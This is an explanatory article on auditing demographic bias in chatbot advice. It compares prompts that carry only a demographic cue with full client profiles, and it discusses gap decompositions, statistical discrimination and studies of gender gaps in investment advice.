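# Demographic bias in language-model advice: prompts with one demographic cue compared with full profiles

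## What is a reduced-context test of language-model advice?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how to invest, what salary to request, which college to aim for and whether a symptom needs a doctor. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then write their own, and their advice can change with the user's sex, race, age or social class. A reduced-context test measures that change when the model is given a single demographic attribute and little or nothing else about the person. Researchers can then compare the result with the same measurement for a fully described person to see whether the extra information makes the advice to different groups more alike.

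Take a request for investment advice, written three ways:

- "What percentage of my savings should I put into shares?"
- "I am a woman. What percentage of my savings should I put into shares?"
- "I am a woman. I am 35, I earn $70,000 a year and I have $40,000 saved. The money is for retirement in 30 years, and I can accept moderate risk. What percentage of my savings should I put into shares?"

The first prompt is a control prompt, which leaves out the attribute. The second is a reduced-context prompt, and the third is a full profile. "I am a woman" is a demographic cue, which is anything in a prompt from which a model can identify or infer a person's group. This cue is explicit because it states the group. A first name, a dialect or a college would be an implicit cue. No prompt in the list shows much by itself, so the second and third each need a matching prompt that replaces "woman" with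 "man" and keeps every other word the same.

Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, sent 33 models pairs of investment prompts that differed by one word. Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, instead gave three models full client descriptions. One client, Michael Anderson, is 28, single and self-employed, earns $300,000 a year, and has an aggressive risk tolerance. He has $200,000 to invest for a house deposit in five years. His name signals his ethnicity and gender, and the pronoun "he" also signals his gender. Agliata and Hasso suspect that so much financial detail may reduce the influence of the demographic cue, but they could not test this because they had no version with only the name for comparison.

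### The counterfactual audit

Both experiments are counterfactual audits. The researcher changes only the demographic attribute in a prompt to find out how the model would have answered the same request from a member of another group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) states the idea compactly. Let C be all the non-demographic content of a prompt, T the template that combines it with a demographic expression, and a and a′ two values of the attribute, such as "woman" and "man". The two prompts are then T(C, a) and T(C, a′). Because both prompts share C and T, any difference between the answers must come from the demographic expression or from chance.

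Holding C fixed matters because real men and women do not write the same prompts. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) attributes two-thirds of the gender difference in the share of equities that GPT-5.2 recommended to differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third to the gender label on otherwise identical prompts. An audit with fixed wording isolates the effect of the label. It is the right way to test how a model responds to a label, but it will understate (or at least misstate) the difference in the advice users receive.

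A chatbot under normal settings picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in two ways. Agliata and Hasso put each of 1,000 client profiles to each model five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same recommendation all five times for 91.5% of profiles, GPT 5.5 for 89.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 for 83.0%. The models were mostly consistent, but their advice still changed for 8.5% to 17.0% of profiles when the prompt stayed the same. A single "woman" answer could therefore differ from a single "man" answer by chance, so auditors repeat the query, or use many variants of the request, and compare averages. They can also switch the randomness off, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did. Each case then yields one fixed answer, so the breadth has to come from testing many cases.

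Changing only one attribute is also difficult. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses a template in which the user gives an age, a gender and a nationality before asking for advice on a fixed task, so a fair comparison changes one of the three and keeps the other two the same. Isolating an attribute is harder when the cue is a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents by varying only first name and surname, notes that names that signal race also signal social class and familiarity, and that no audit based on names can fully separate these signals.

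### From résumés to language models

The method predates language models. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a protected characteristic and count the replies. Such experiments go back at least to 1970. In the best known, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used names to signal race on otherwise comparable résumés.

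Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied the design to language models on a large scale. They had a model write 70 decision questions on matters such as mortgage approvals, visas and a job offer, with "yes" always the good outcome for the person concerned. Each question had blanks for age, race and gender, and filling them with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories produced 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". They then compared each group with a 60-year-old white man and expressed the differences in log odds, where a score of +1.0 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effect was smaller when a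 name implied the person's race than when the prompt stated it.

Those results describe a model several generations old. The prompts also differ from a reduced-context test in two ways. First, the imagined user is a decision-maker, not the person seeking advice. Second, the sample hiring question includes a paragraph about the applicant's references, interview and lack of experience, so the demographic label comes with many other details. Tamkin and colleagues varied the label and the style of the question, but not how much context the prompt gave.

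### The group gap and how to measure it

The group gap is the average difference in advice between two prompts that differ only in the demographic cue. Each type of prompt has its own. Suppose that a model, over many repetitions, recommends 55% in shares to the woman of the bare prompt and 60% to the man, and that with the full profile the figures are 62% and 63%. The reduced-context gap is then −5 percentage points and the full-profile gap is −1. What a comparison of the two prompt types seeks is the difference between those gaps:

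reduced-context gap − full-profile gap = (55 − 60) − (62 − 63) = −4 points

In this invented case, the full profile shrinks the gap from five points to one. It also raises the recommendation for both people, but the part of the rise they share cancels out in the subtraction, as it should. If the full-profile gap had been +5, the formula would have given −10, which looks like a large improvement even though the gap would be just as wide and favour the other person. A report should therefore give both gaps as well as their difference. Foltyn and Olsson found that models advised women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in equity funds than men, and that richer information about the investor shrank this gap without closing it. Why a gap shrinks is a separate question, since the model may rely less on group stereotypes to supply missing details or may simply give the label less weight.

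Advice comes in several forms, and so does the gap:

- An amount: Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ask what starting salary a software engineer in Seattle should request, which gives a gap in dollars.
- A yes or no: Tonneau and colleagues also ask whether two days of unexplained weight loss call for a doctor, and here the gap is a difference in the proportion of "yes" answers.
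- A rating: Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, have models act as a school counsellor and choose among four options, such as a scale from the workforce to a good university, which they score from 1 to 4.
- A list: Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, have models pick 20 films, songs or colleges out of 500 and check how far two people's lists coincide.

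The usual measure for comparing lists is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of different items on the two together. If two lists of 20 films have 10 in common, they contain 30 different films, so the similarity is 10/30, or about 0.33. Andre and colleagues subtract the similarity from 1 and call the result bias. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests that includes recommendation, compared lists for each demographic variant with lists from a neutral request. On one set of lists, DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.30, which means that lists of equal length shared a little under half their items. Jaccard similarity measures how much a list changed, but not what changed. Andre and colleagues therefore also looked at which films Google's Gemma 3 4B chose, and found that action films made up 40.5% of the list for "a boy" and 14.8% for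 "a girl".

All of these are hard to apply to free text. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), one man is advised to build an emergency fund of six months' expenses, and one woman is advised to build one of at least three months' expenses. The contrast is a useful illustration, but one pair of answers can't establish an average difference, and two answers can differ in wording without differing in substance. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* therefore requires similar behaviour rather than matching text, and uses a second model's quality score as a proxy for behaviour.

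### Three things that go by the name of context

A researcher can add at least three kinds of material to a bare prompt, so the claim that more context reduces bias is too vague to test.

Decision-relevant facts are those about the person that should affect the advice, such as an investor's income and time horizon, a student's grades, or a patient's symptoms. They give the model a better basis for advice than a group average, so they are the most likely to shrink a gap in advice between groups. Further identity attributes, such as race or marital status on top of gender, also tell the model more about the person, but each is another label it may respond to. Setting details, such as the employer's name or how selective it is, describe the situation and not the person. A prompt can include many of them without giving the model any more information about the applicant.

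In Adamczyk and colleagues' college-counselling results, students described only as Asian and female scored 0.36 points above an unlabelled student on the four-point scale. The gap was 0.46 points after the researchers added neutral background, such as three years at the school and a typical student's work, but no grades. The added background did not close the gap, but the researchers do not report a test of the difference between the two figures, so the results do not establish that the background widened it.

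The same attribute can belong to different categories in different studies. Income is a decision-relevant fact in an investor's profile, while "low-income" is the demographic label under test in the schooling experiment. Age is also hard to classify. Agliata and Hasso sort their nine client attributes into financial ones (risk tolerance, horizon, goal, income), demographic ones (gender, ethnicity) and life-cycle ones (age, family, employment), which may or may not be relevant. All three models recommended safer portfolios for older clients even when the time horizon was stated. One can defend this because an older person has fewer years left whatever the horizon, or object that the horizon already accounts for age.

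### When a difference counts as bias

Calling a measured gap between groups "bias" is a judgement about what the advice ought to be. Tonneau and colleagues define bias as a difference between groups in a setting where demographics should not affect the outcome, and this working definition suits most of these experiments. They chose their prompts to fit the definition. The salary questions include every legitimate determinant of pay, and the medical questions cover only cases in which the right course of action does not depend on race or gender.

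Some questions fail that condition. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies only to men, so the same answer for men and women would be wrong for one group. Film recommendations are less clear, because a difference may be bias or personalisation that the user wants.

Whether a response to a bare prompt counts as biased can depend on the standard used. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two standards that researchers use, equal treatment of groups and agreement with real-world figures. If women tolerate less investment risk than men on average, a model told only that a client is a woman could recommend fewer shares and agree with the figures. It would still be treating her according to other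 women's habits, which is bias under the equal-treatment standard. That standard seems better for advice, since a model that lacks a client's risk tolerance can ask for it or give her the general answer it would give a man. Once she has stated her risk tolerance, there is much less reason to rely on averages.

### Why the control prompt is not neutral ground

Many audits compare each group with the control prompt instead of with another group. For numerical outcomes, these comparisons also give the gap between two groups, because the control score cancels out when one difference is subtracted from the other. In the label-only version of graduation planning, Adamczyk and colleagues found that low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control, "a student", and affluent students scored 0.39 above it. The gap between the two groups is therefore 0.39 − (−0.59) = 0.98 points.

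A gap against the control can mislead on its own, because a model may treat an unmarked person as a member of some group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to name the user's race, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 answered "White" for nearly all prompts that contained no cue, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Unknown". In an experiment by Andre and colleagues, 91.3% of the films Gemma 3 12B gave a user with no stated attributes were Western, compared with 94.0% for "an American" and 22.0% for "a Japanese". The gaps against the control show only whose tastes the model treats as the default, but they make the American's list look almost free of bias and the Japanese user's list look heavily biased.

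Any added phrase may shift an answer, whichever group it names. An auditor could therefore also make the opposite error, mistaking a shift common to Black and White cues for racial bias, by comparing only the Black cue with the no-cue control. Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved the answer to each prompt from its no-cue value. The shifts for Black and White cues of the same type correlated at about 0.98, so the two cues largely moved the same answers in the same way. A high correlation does not rule out a constant difference between the groups.

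When the advice is a list, each person's similarity to the control list doesn't determine how similar the two people's lists are to each other. A woman's list and a man's list might each keep 10 of the 20 films on the control list and add 10 new ones, giving each a similarity of 0.33 to the control. The two lists are identical if they keep and add the same films, but they have no films in common if they keep different halves of the control list and add different films.

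## Why would a model treat a bare label differently from the same label in a full profile?

A model given only a client's sex will still recommend a percentage to put into shares, although a sensible answer depends on the client's savings, time horizon and tolerance for risk. One explanation for the resulting gap between advice to men and women is imputation, in which the model fills in the missing facts from what it associates with each sex. A full profile supplies those facts, so the model has less to infer. But the label may also change the advice directly, even when two clients match in every other respect, and adding more detail to the profile would not remove that effect.

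### Splitting the gap

A little algebra separates the two. Let f(g, x) be the advice a model gives to a person of group g with facts x. Let q(x|g) be the probability that the model in effect gives to the facts x when the prompt names only the group. On the bare prompt, the average advice to men (m) is the sum over all x of q(x|m) f(m, x), and the average advice to women (w) is the sum of q(x|w) f(w, x). Now add and subtract the advice that women would get if the model assumed men's facts for them. The difference between the averages then falls into two sums:

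reduced-context gap = Σ q(x|m) [f(m, x) − f(w, x)] + Σ [q(x|m) − q(x|w)] f(w, x)

The first sum is the direct label effect, averaged over the facts the model assumes for men. The second is the imputation part, which is zero if the model assumes the same facts for everyone. Social scientists call this the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised it in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder used it in 1973 to separate the part of a wage gap that comes from differences in workers' characteristics from the part that comes from unequal pay for the same characteristics.

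Suppose a hypothetical model recommends an equity share, in per cent, of 30 + 5 × risk tolerance, plus 0.5 percentage points for men. Risk tolerance is measured on a scale from 1 to 10. When the prompt omits it, the model uses a default of 6.3 for a man and 6.0 for a woman.

- Bare label, man: 30 + 5 × 6.3 + 0.5 = 62.0
- Bare label, woman: 30 + 5 × 6.0 = 60.0
- Full profile with a tolerance of 6, man: 60.5
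- Full profile with a tolerance of 6, woman: 60.0

The bare label gives a gap of 2.0 points, of which 0.5 comes from the label and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from imputation. The full profile gives a gap of 0.5 whether the tolerance is 2 or 9, because this label adds the same amount at every tolerance level.

A real label's effect may vary with tolerance. Suppose the model recommends 24 + 6 × tolerance to men and 30 + 5 × tolerance to women, with the same assumed tolerances as before. The bare gap is now 61.8 − 60.0 = 1.8 points. At the tolerance the model assumes for men, the label accounts for 0.3 points of this gap and imputation for 1.5. At the tolerance it assumes for women, imputation accounts for all 1.8. Both splits are valid, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either. The full-profile gap depends on the tolerance given in the profile: men get 2 points more than women at a tolerance of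 8, but 2 points less at a tolerance of 4. A single full profile is therefore poor evidence of the label's general effect.

Even a full profile leaves some things out. If a client states their risk tolerance but not their wealth, the model may still assume that a man is wealthier than a woman, and that assumption would then explain some of the remaining gap. The gap that Foltyn and Olsson still found with richer prompts could therefore come from a direct effect of the label, from guesses about whatever those prompts left out, or from both.

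Choukhmane and colleagues split a different gap into the part due to the gender label and the part due to what men and women wrote. Men's prompts were much more likely to mention stocks, and women's were more likely to mention debt and safe, liquid savings. Here too, the model's response to the label could include imputation, because people who write their own prompts leave a lot unsaid.

### From bookkeeping to mechanism

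The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any model that gives two groups different advice, even one that forms nothing like an assumption about risk tolerance. Researchers don't observe q directly. They can ask the model to guess the client's tolerance, but that guess may not be the one that shaped the advice. The decomposition also assumes that f is the same function in both kinds of prompt, so that stating a fact replaces a guess and changes nothing else.

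The best evidence for imputation among these sources comes from a simulated shopping study. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price. They asked it to fill in blanks such as the price it had paid last time. As the current price rose, the model gave higher past prices, higher prices for a competing product and more days left before expiry. In a real experiment, changing today's price cannot change what the customer paid last month. Demand also fell as the price rose among about 1,000 people in a representative US sample, whereas the model's demand rose first and then fell.

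Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that someone has set the price at $5 and changed nothing else. It can also mean that the customer happens to find it at $5, which is a clue to what kind of shop this is and what its rivals charge. Ordinary text mostly supports the second reading. If a model reads "I am a woman" in the same way, the phrase becomes a clue to her savings and her attitude to risk. Extending the argument from prices to people is an inference, though a fairly natural one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, argues more generally that models treat an experimental prompt as a request for a plausible scenario, and so mix the treatment up with background assumptions. The shopping results also show that the model's guesses and its purchases both moved with the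 price, but not that the guesses caused the purchases.

The same experiments undermine the assumption that f stays fixed. Gui and Toubia expanded the customer description in twelve stages, from 14 demographic variables to 30 variables that included financial literacy and personality. The model's predictions of real people's choices improved at first and then got worse. They suggest that a fact gains weight merely because the prompt mentions it. If so, a full profile both corrects the model's guesses and changes how much weight the model gives each fact.

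*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a precise edit to the text, such as replacing one gendered word with another, changes the meaning imprecisely because it also alters word frequencies and other features that go along with the intended change. On this view, "the effect of gender" has no single value that an experiment could measure. Researchers can address this by comparing the demographic edit with harmless edits of similar size. If swapping "savings" for "money" moves the answer by half a point, a half-point shift for "man" is weak evidence that the model is responding to gender.

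### Other ways for a full profile to shrink the gap

If the gap comes from imputation, it should shrink when the prompt states the facts the model had been guessing. At least three other processes would produce the same result.

One strong fact in a full profile may settle the answer. When Gui and Toubia told the simulated customer what a competing product cost, its decisions about Coca-Cola reduced to a simple rule: buy if the price is no higher than the competitor's, and otherwise don't. A stated risk tolerance could similarly determine a portfolio recommendation. The label would then have almost no effect, except in cases close to the threshold, where it might still change the decision. A full profile can weaken the label's effect in this way even if the model never assumed different facts for the two groups.

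A label may appear to matter less in a full profile because the other details have already brought the answer close to the top of the scale. Suppose a cue adds 0.4 to the log odds of a "yes", whatever else the prompt contains. If the model would otherwise answer "yes" half the time, the cue raises that to about 60%. If a full set of symptoms has already brought the figure to 98%, the same cue raises it to about 98.7%. The gap falls from ten percentage points to less than one, even though the cue's effect on the log odds is the same. The four-point scales in the school-counselling experiment have a similar limit, because a label cannot raise a score above 4.

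The direction of the label's effect may also depend on the stated facts. In the second invented model above, men get more than women at a high risk tolerance and less at a low one. A researcher who tests equal numbers of clients at tolerances of 4 and 8 will find an average gap of zero, even though the label changes the recommendation for every client in the sample.

Each of these explanations needs different evidence. If one fact settles the answer, adding that fact alone to the label should shrink the gap nearly as much as the full profile does. A ceiling should bunch answers at the end of the scale, and the gap should return when the researcher picks less clear-cut cases. To detect offsetting, the researcher has to measure the gap for each profile separately, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

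### When the bare label gives the smaller gap

Developers train chatbots to avoid judging people by race or sex. This rule most obviously applies when a prompt contains little besides a demographic label, so a model may give the same answer whichever group the label names. In a long profile, the label is one detail among many, or only a name suggests it, and the training may have less effect. The gap between groups would then be larger with full profiles than with bare labels.

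Whether a model recognises a reference to race seems to matter. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3's safety training reduced its agreement with openly racist statements but strengthened stereotyped associations where "black" and "white" could also be colours. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites other work in which such training suppressed overt stereotyping but left the underlying associations intact.

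Suppression can also make it misleading to split the gap into a direct label effect and imputation. Suppose the first invented model, with its half-point preference for men, gives the same answer for men and women whenever it sees a bare label. The reduced-context gap is then 0 and the full-profile gap is 0.5. Treating the full-profile gap as the direct label effect and the rest as imputation gives an imputation part of −0.5, as though the model had assumed that women were bolder investors. The model made no such assumption, and the −0.5 arises because f is a different function for the bare prompt than for the full profile.

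### What it can mean for a profile to "hide" bias

When a gap appears with a bare label but not with a full profile, "the profile hides the model's bias" can describe three different situations.

**The effect may disappear once the profile supplies the facts.** On this reading, the bare-label gap came entirely from the model using the label to guess missing facts, and the model treats fully described men and women alike. It would then be misleading to say that a full profile "hides" the bias, though the bias is still real for users who write short prompts. To support this reading, a researcher has to show that the remaining gap is close to zero, and failing to find a gap is not enough. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, provide a good example from hospital records. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two discharged patients to call first,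 and replaced one patient's insurer and route of admission with values drawn from those of another racial group. Over 1,200 pairs, this moved the model's choices by 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), well inside the five-point margin they had fixed in advance. For one set of closely matched patients, however, the interval reached 5.3 points, so they could not rule out a small effect in that set.

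**The effect is present but too small to detect.** Suppose recommendations to each group vary with a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings of the request. At the conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an auditor needs about 100 answers per group to detect the 2-point gap in the invented example. The half-point gap requires about 1,570, because a gap a quarter of the size takes sixteen times the sample. (Matched pairs of prompts usually require fewer.) An auditor who collects 100 answers per group will therefore probably find bias with the bare label and none with the full profile, even though the direct effect of the label is half a point in both.

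**An opposite effect cancels the first.** *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can reveal such cancellation. A model has to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour. Before choosing an urn, the model states how reliable it thinks the report is. An answer of one half means that the report carries no information, so the model in effect disregards it. Only the description of the participant changes. In the most extreme configuration, the model disregarded 46% of reports from a participant described as Black and 9% from one described as white. But when the models gave any other answer, they rated the Black participant's reports as slightly more reliable.

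An average over all the answers mixes these two tendencies. With invented figures, let a model decline 40% of a Black participant's reports and rate the others at 0.70, and let it decline 20% of a white participant's reports and rate the others at 0.65. The averages are:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.62

The gap in average trust is zero, yet the model ignores one participant twice as often as the other. An auditor who discards the refusals would wrongly conclude that the model favours the Black participant. Arnold and colleagues used short descriptions rather than full profiles, and their participant supplies evidence rather than seeking advice. But the same arithmetic applies to advice whenever a model can refuse, hedge or refer the user to a professional instead of answering.

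### Statistical discrimination

Economists worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. An employer cannot see how skilled an applicant is, and has only an imperfect test and some idea of how the applicant's group performs on average. Edmund Phelps proposed a model of this in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set it out as an equation:

estimated skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

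Here γ is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill rather than error. Two applicants might both score 70 but come from groups with averages of 60 and 50. If γ is 0.5, the employer's estimates are 65 and 60. If γ is 0.9, they are 69 and 68. With no test, the employer has only the group averages, so the estimates differ by the full 10 points. The gap shrinks steadily as information about the individual improves, as the imputation account predicts for a model. The equation has no counterpart to the direct label effect, because a perfectly reliable test removes the group average from the estimate.

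Aigner and Cain also show that a test can be more reliable for one group than for another. If the two groups have the same average skill, the group with the more reliable test then gets higher estimates than the other at the same high score and lower estimates at the same low score. Phelps had assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, and noted that a common college admission test predicted grades less reliably for Black students. Whichever group has the more reliable test, the pattern matches the second invented model, where the average gap is a poor guide to what happens to any particular client.

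The cost of screening matters more in Kenneth Arrow's version, which goes back to his 1971 working paper, *The Theory of Discrimination*. As the economists Borjas and Goldberg summarise it, workers of identical productivity may earn different wages when screening is expensive and employers start with different expectations of each group. This argument is hard to use in defence of a chatbot, which can ask another question with almost no effort.

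The analogy between employers and models has limits. Aigner and Cain insist that employers' beliefs about group averages must be correct, because firms that misjudge workers will lose out to firms that don't. Even if that argument holds for firms, it is hard to see what similar pressure would correct a model's assumption about women and risk. The model learns that assumption from training text, where stereotypes are at least as common as statistics.

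The second failure concerns γ. In the theory, the employer relies on each piece of information in proportion to what it predicts. Wu and Xiao tested whether models do this by asking four of them to choose the more urgent of two patients in a simulated task. Some of the numbers describing the patients tended to differ between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how well those numbers predicted actual risk. The models also saw 80 past patients with their risk scores. When the group-linked numbers predicted nothing, an ordinary statistical model fitted to the same 80 patients put no weight on them, on average. Switching those numbers to the other group's values still moved the language models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points.

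Wu and Xiao then made the numbers increasingly predictive, which raised the statistical model's reliance on them from 0 to 23 points. The language models barely reacted. Pooled over three of them, reliance rose by 0.05 points for each point of increase in the statistical model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 24 points to 21, so it ended up close to the statistical model's 23 without having followed its increase. The format also mattered. Qwen3.7-max's reliance on the worthless information was 26.8 points when the categories appeared as "level 1" to "level 4", and 10.1 when the same categories appeared as arbitrary codes.

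No prompt in the simulation named a group, so these results concern facts correlated with group membership, not the label itself. Full profiles are made up of such facts, including postcode and income band. These facts can make advice differ between groups even when the label no longer affects it, and an audit that changes only the label will miss that difference.

### Individuating information

Psychologists ask the same question about impressions of people. They use the term "individuating information" for what is known about a person beyond the group they belong to. In experiments published in 1980, Anne Locksley and colleagues found that even a short account of someone's behaviour could displace gender stereotypes in judgements about that person. If models worked like this, adding one relevant fact to a label would reduce its influence almost as much as adding a full profile.

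Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense*, offer a theory that allows stereotypes more influence. They treat forming an impression as a problem of coherence, in which the concepts that apply to a person support or inhibit one another until they settle into the combination that fits together best. The stereotype and the individual facts enter this process together, so a stereotype can change the meaning of a known fact as well as fill in a missing one. For example, a two-year career break might suggest childcare in a woman's profile and a failed business in a man's, so a reader could infer different facts from the same words. In the notation above, this difference would count as a direct label effect, but it would look more like imputation to anyone who could follow the reasoning.

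The human evidence is also more mixed than the simple version of Locksley's result suggests. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* reports that, according to reviews of the research, a person's gender has a small but significant effect on how others judge them. Its experiments tested whether the effect is small because people consider case details more informative than gender. If so, gender should have counted for more when the case details were less informative, but it did not. Participants still used gender stereotypes in their judgements, so a small gap in the presence of other information did not show that they had stopped using them.

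Locksley's participants treated information as individuating only if it bore on the trait in question, but the models in Wu and Xiao's task gave considerable weight to numbers that were irrelevant to the outcome. A full profile might therefore reduce a model's reliance on the label by giving it other irrelevant details to rely on.

### Dilution

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported in 1981 that people make less extreme predictions about a person from an informative category when they also learn irrelevant facts about that person. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. If the same effect occurs in models, adding an irrelevant detail such as an investor's favourite colour should shrink the gap between groups, at least slightly. Imputation implies that such details should have no effect, because the model would still have to guess the investor's risk tolerance.

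Researchers disagree about why dilution happens in people, and their explanations lead to different predictions. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the extra facts in the original experiments made the person seem less typical of the category. Facts that made the person seem more typical could have the opposite effect. A prompt about a woman who also likes gardening and romantic novels might then widen the gap, although neither detail has anything to do with shares. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the ordinary rules of conversation. People assume that nobody would mention a fact unless it mattered. A chatbot trained on human conversation may well have learned to make the same assumption, which would fit Gui and Toubia's finding that stated facts gain weight.

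There is little evidence on whether irrelevant detail dilutes the effect of a label in models. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) added irrelevant text to medical cases and tested whether models judged that the case contained enough information for an answer. Adding about eight tokens, or a few words, made all five models more likely to answer that it did not. Letting the models reason first greatly reduced this tendency, although Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it when the added text doubled or quadrupled the length of the case. This is only a partial parallel, because the experiment measured how readily models reached a conclusion, not how much a demographic label affected it. Adamczyk and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they added a neutral school background to their counselling prompts. Dilution should have reduced the score advantage of students described as Asian and female, but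 the advantage did not shrink.

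## Does the gender gap in financial advice shrink when the investor is described more fully?

The most direct evidence, from Foltyn and Olsson, suggests that describing the investor more fully narrows the gap but doesn't close it. They found the 1.8-point shortfall for women across five vendors, across model generations, and in both simpler and more complex models. They tested the sparse and richer prompts in the same experiment, so differences between research teams' methods can't explain the narrowing.

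A gap of 1.8 points is hard to notice in a single answer. For a woman with $40,000 to invest, it means $720 less in equity funds. If shares return 6.4 percentage points a year more than bonds, a lump sum invested with the smaller equity share ends up about 4% lower after 40 years than it would with the larger share. Because the gap appears across vendors, it is hard to attribute to one company's training choices. A likelier source is something the models have in common, most obviously the text they learned from.

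### An audit in which the model guesses the client's wealth

Kriti Mahajan's *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* appears to show a much larger narrowing. Mahajan gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented Indian personas with the same request for financial advice and collected 31,734 answers. The personas did not state the person's wealth. GPT-4o estimated each person's wealth, savings and monthly income, both at present and after following the advice. Mahajan added the three figures and called the sum "total resources". The sum is slightly odd because it adds monthly income to two amounts the person holds, but wealth makes up most of it.

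The model's estimates of investors' wealth before the advice show directly what it assumes about men and women, whereas most audits can only infer those assumptions from the recommendations. But a gap in assumed wealth does not establish a gap in advice, because a model could assume that a woman is poorer and still give her the same investment advice as a man.

Mahajan built three sets of personas. In the "gender-only" set, the men's starting resources averaged 60.1% more than the women's, and the gap after the advice was 46.8%. When the persona also included one of India's 777 districts, the gap was 2.5% before the advice and 7.9% after. When it included a caste category instead, the gap was 69.9% before and 49.4% after. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender to estimate a person's means when the prompt leaves out where the person lives. If that were right, it would be a very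 clear case of imputation, with one added fact removing nearly all of the gap.

However, the sets differ in more than the district. The "gender-only" personas also vary in age, education, employment and residence. They combine 13 ages, from 18 to 70, with six descriptions of education, three of employment and three of residence, which makes 702 matched pairs of a man and a woman. The caste set covers the same 13 ages, but the district set appears to contain only 25-year-olds. (The paper is inconsistent about this. Mahajan writes that the caste set has the fixed age, and one table lists 18-year-olds in the district set. But the table that describes the dataset gives the district set a single age, and the breakdowns by age show that it is 25.) The district personas should therefore be compared with the 25-year-olds in the other two sets. In the table below, a plus sign means that men's average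 total resources were higher.

| Personas | Gap before advice | Gap after advice |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, no district or caste | +60.1% | +46.8% |
| All ages, caste added | +69.9% | +49.4% |
| Age 25, no district or caste | −3.6% | +3.6% |
| Age 25, caste added | −1.0% | +2.6% |
| Age 25, district added | +2.5% | +7.9% |

The fall from 60.1% to 2.5% comes almost entirely from leaving out the older personas, because there was no large gap among 25-year-olds even without a district. The figures also don't show that adding a district widened the gap. Without a district, there are only 54 pairs of 25-year-olds, and neither of their gaps differs reliably from zero.

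The gap is large among older personas. At 70, the model assumed that men had 362,300 rupees (54.2%) more than women. These personas make up one in thirteen of the total but account for 28% of the average gap in rupees. At 18, 25 and 30, the model assumed that women were slightly better off, though these differences could be due to chance. This pattern would make sense if the model treats wealth as the product of a career and assumes that men had better-paid careers. It is hard to infer 45 years of earnings from a 70-year-old persona's education and current employment, so the model has to guess more.

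A few rich, old personas dominate the averages, so the medians are very different. In the gender-only set, the median man started with 27,000 rupees and the median woman with 25,000, a gap of 8%, compared with 60% between the averages. After the advice, the medians were 120,000 for men and 100,000 for women. The model gave the typical man and woman similar starting amounts but projected more growth for the man.

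That growth reflects the effect of the advice more closely than the starting figures do. It is the gap after the advice minus the gap before it, or how much more the men were expected to gain than the women. Among 25-year-olds, it was 4,400 rupees without the district and 4,900 with it, so the extra information changed it little.

GPT-4o's estimates rose and fell with the wealth of the region, and their state averages correlated at more than 0.8 with GDP per head. But a rich district raises the estimate for men and women alike, so there was no strong reason to expect the district to change the gap between them. No persona stated the person's own wealth, which would have replaced the model's guess about it.

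The text of the answers also casts doubt on the idea that the district made the advice more equal. In the district set, 42.9% of the answers to men mentioned risky assets such as individual stocks, compared with 33.5% of the answers to women. Family or a spouse came up in 8.9% of the answers to women and 1.9% of those to men. The assumed starting resources in this set were nearly the same for both sexes, so a guess that the women were much poorer does not explain these differences. The cause could have been another guess, about the women's appetite for risk or their family duties, or the gender label itself.

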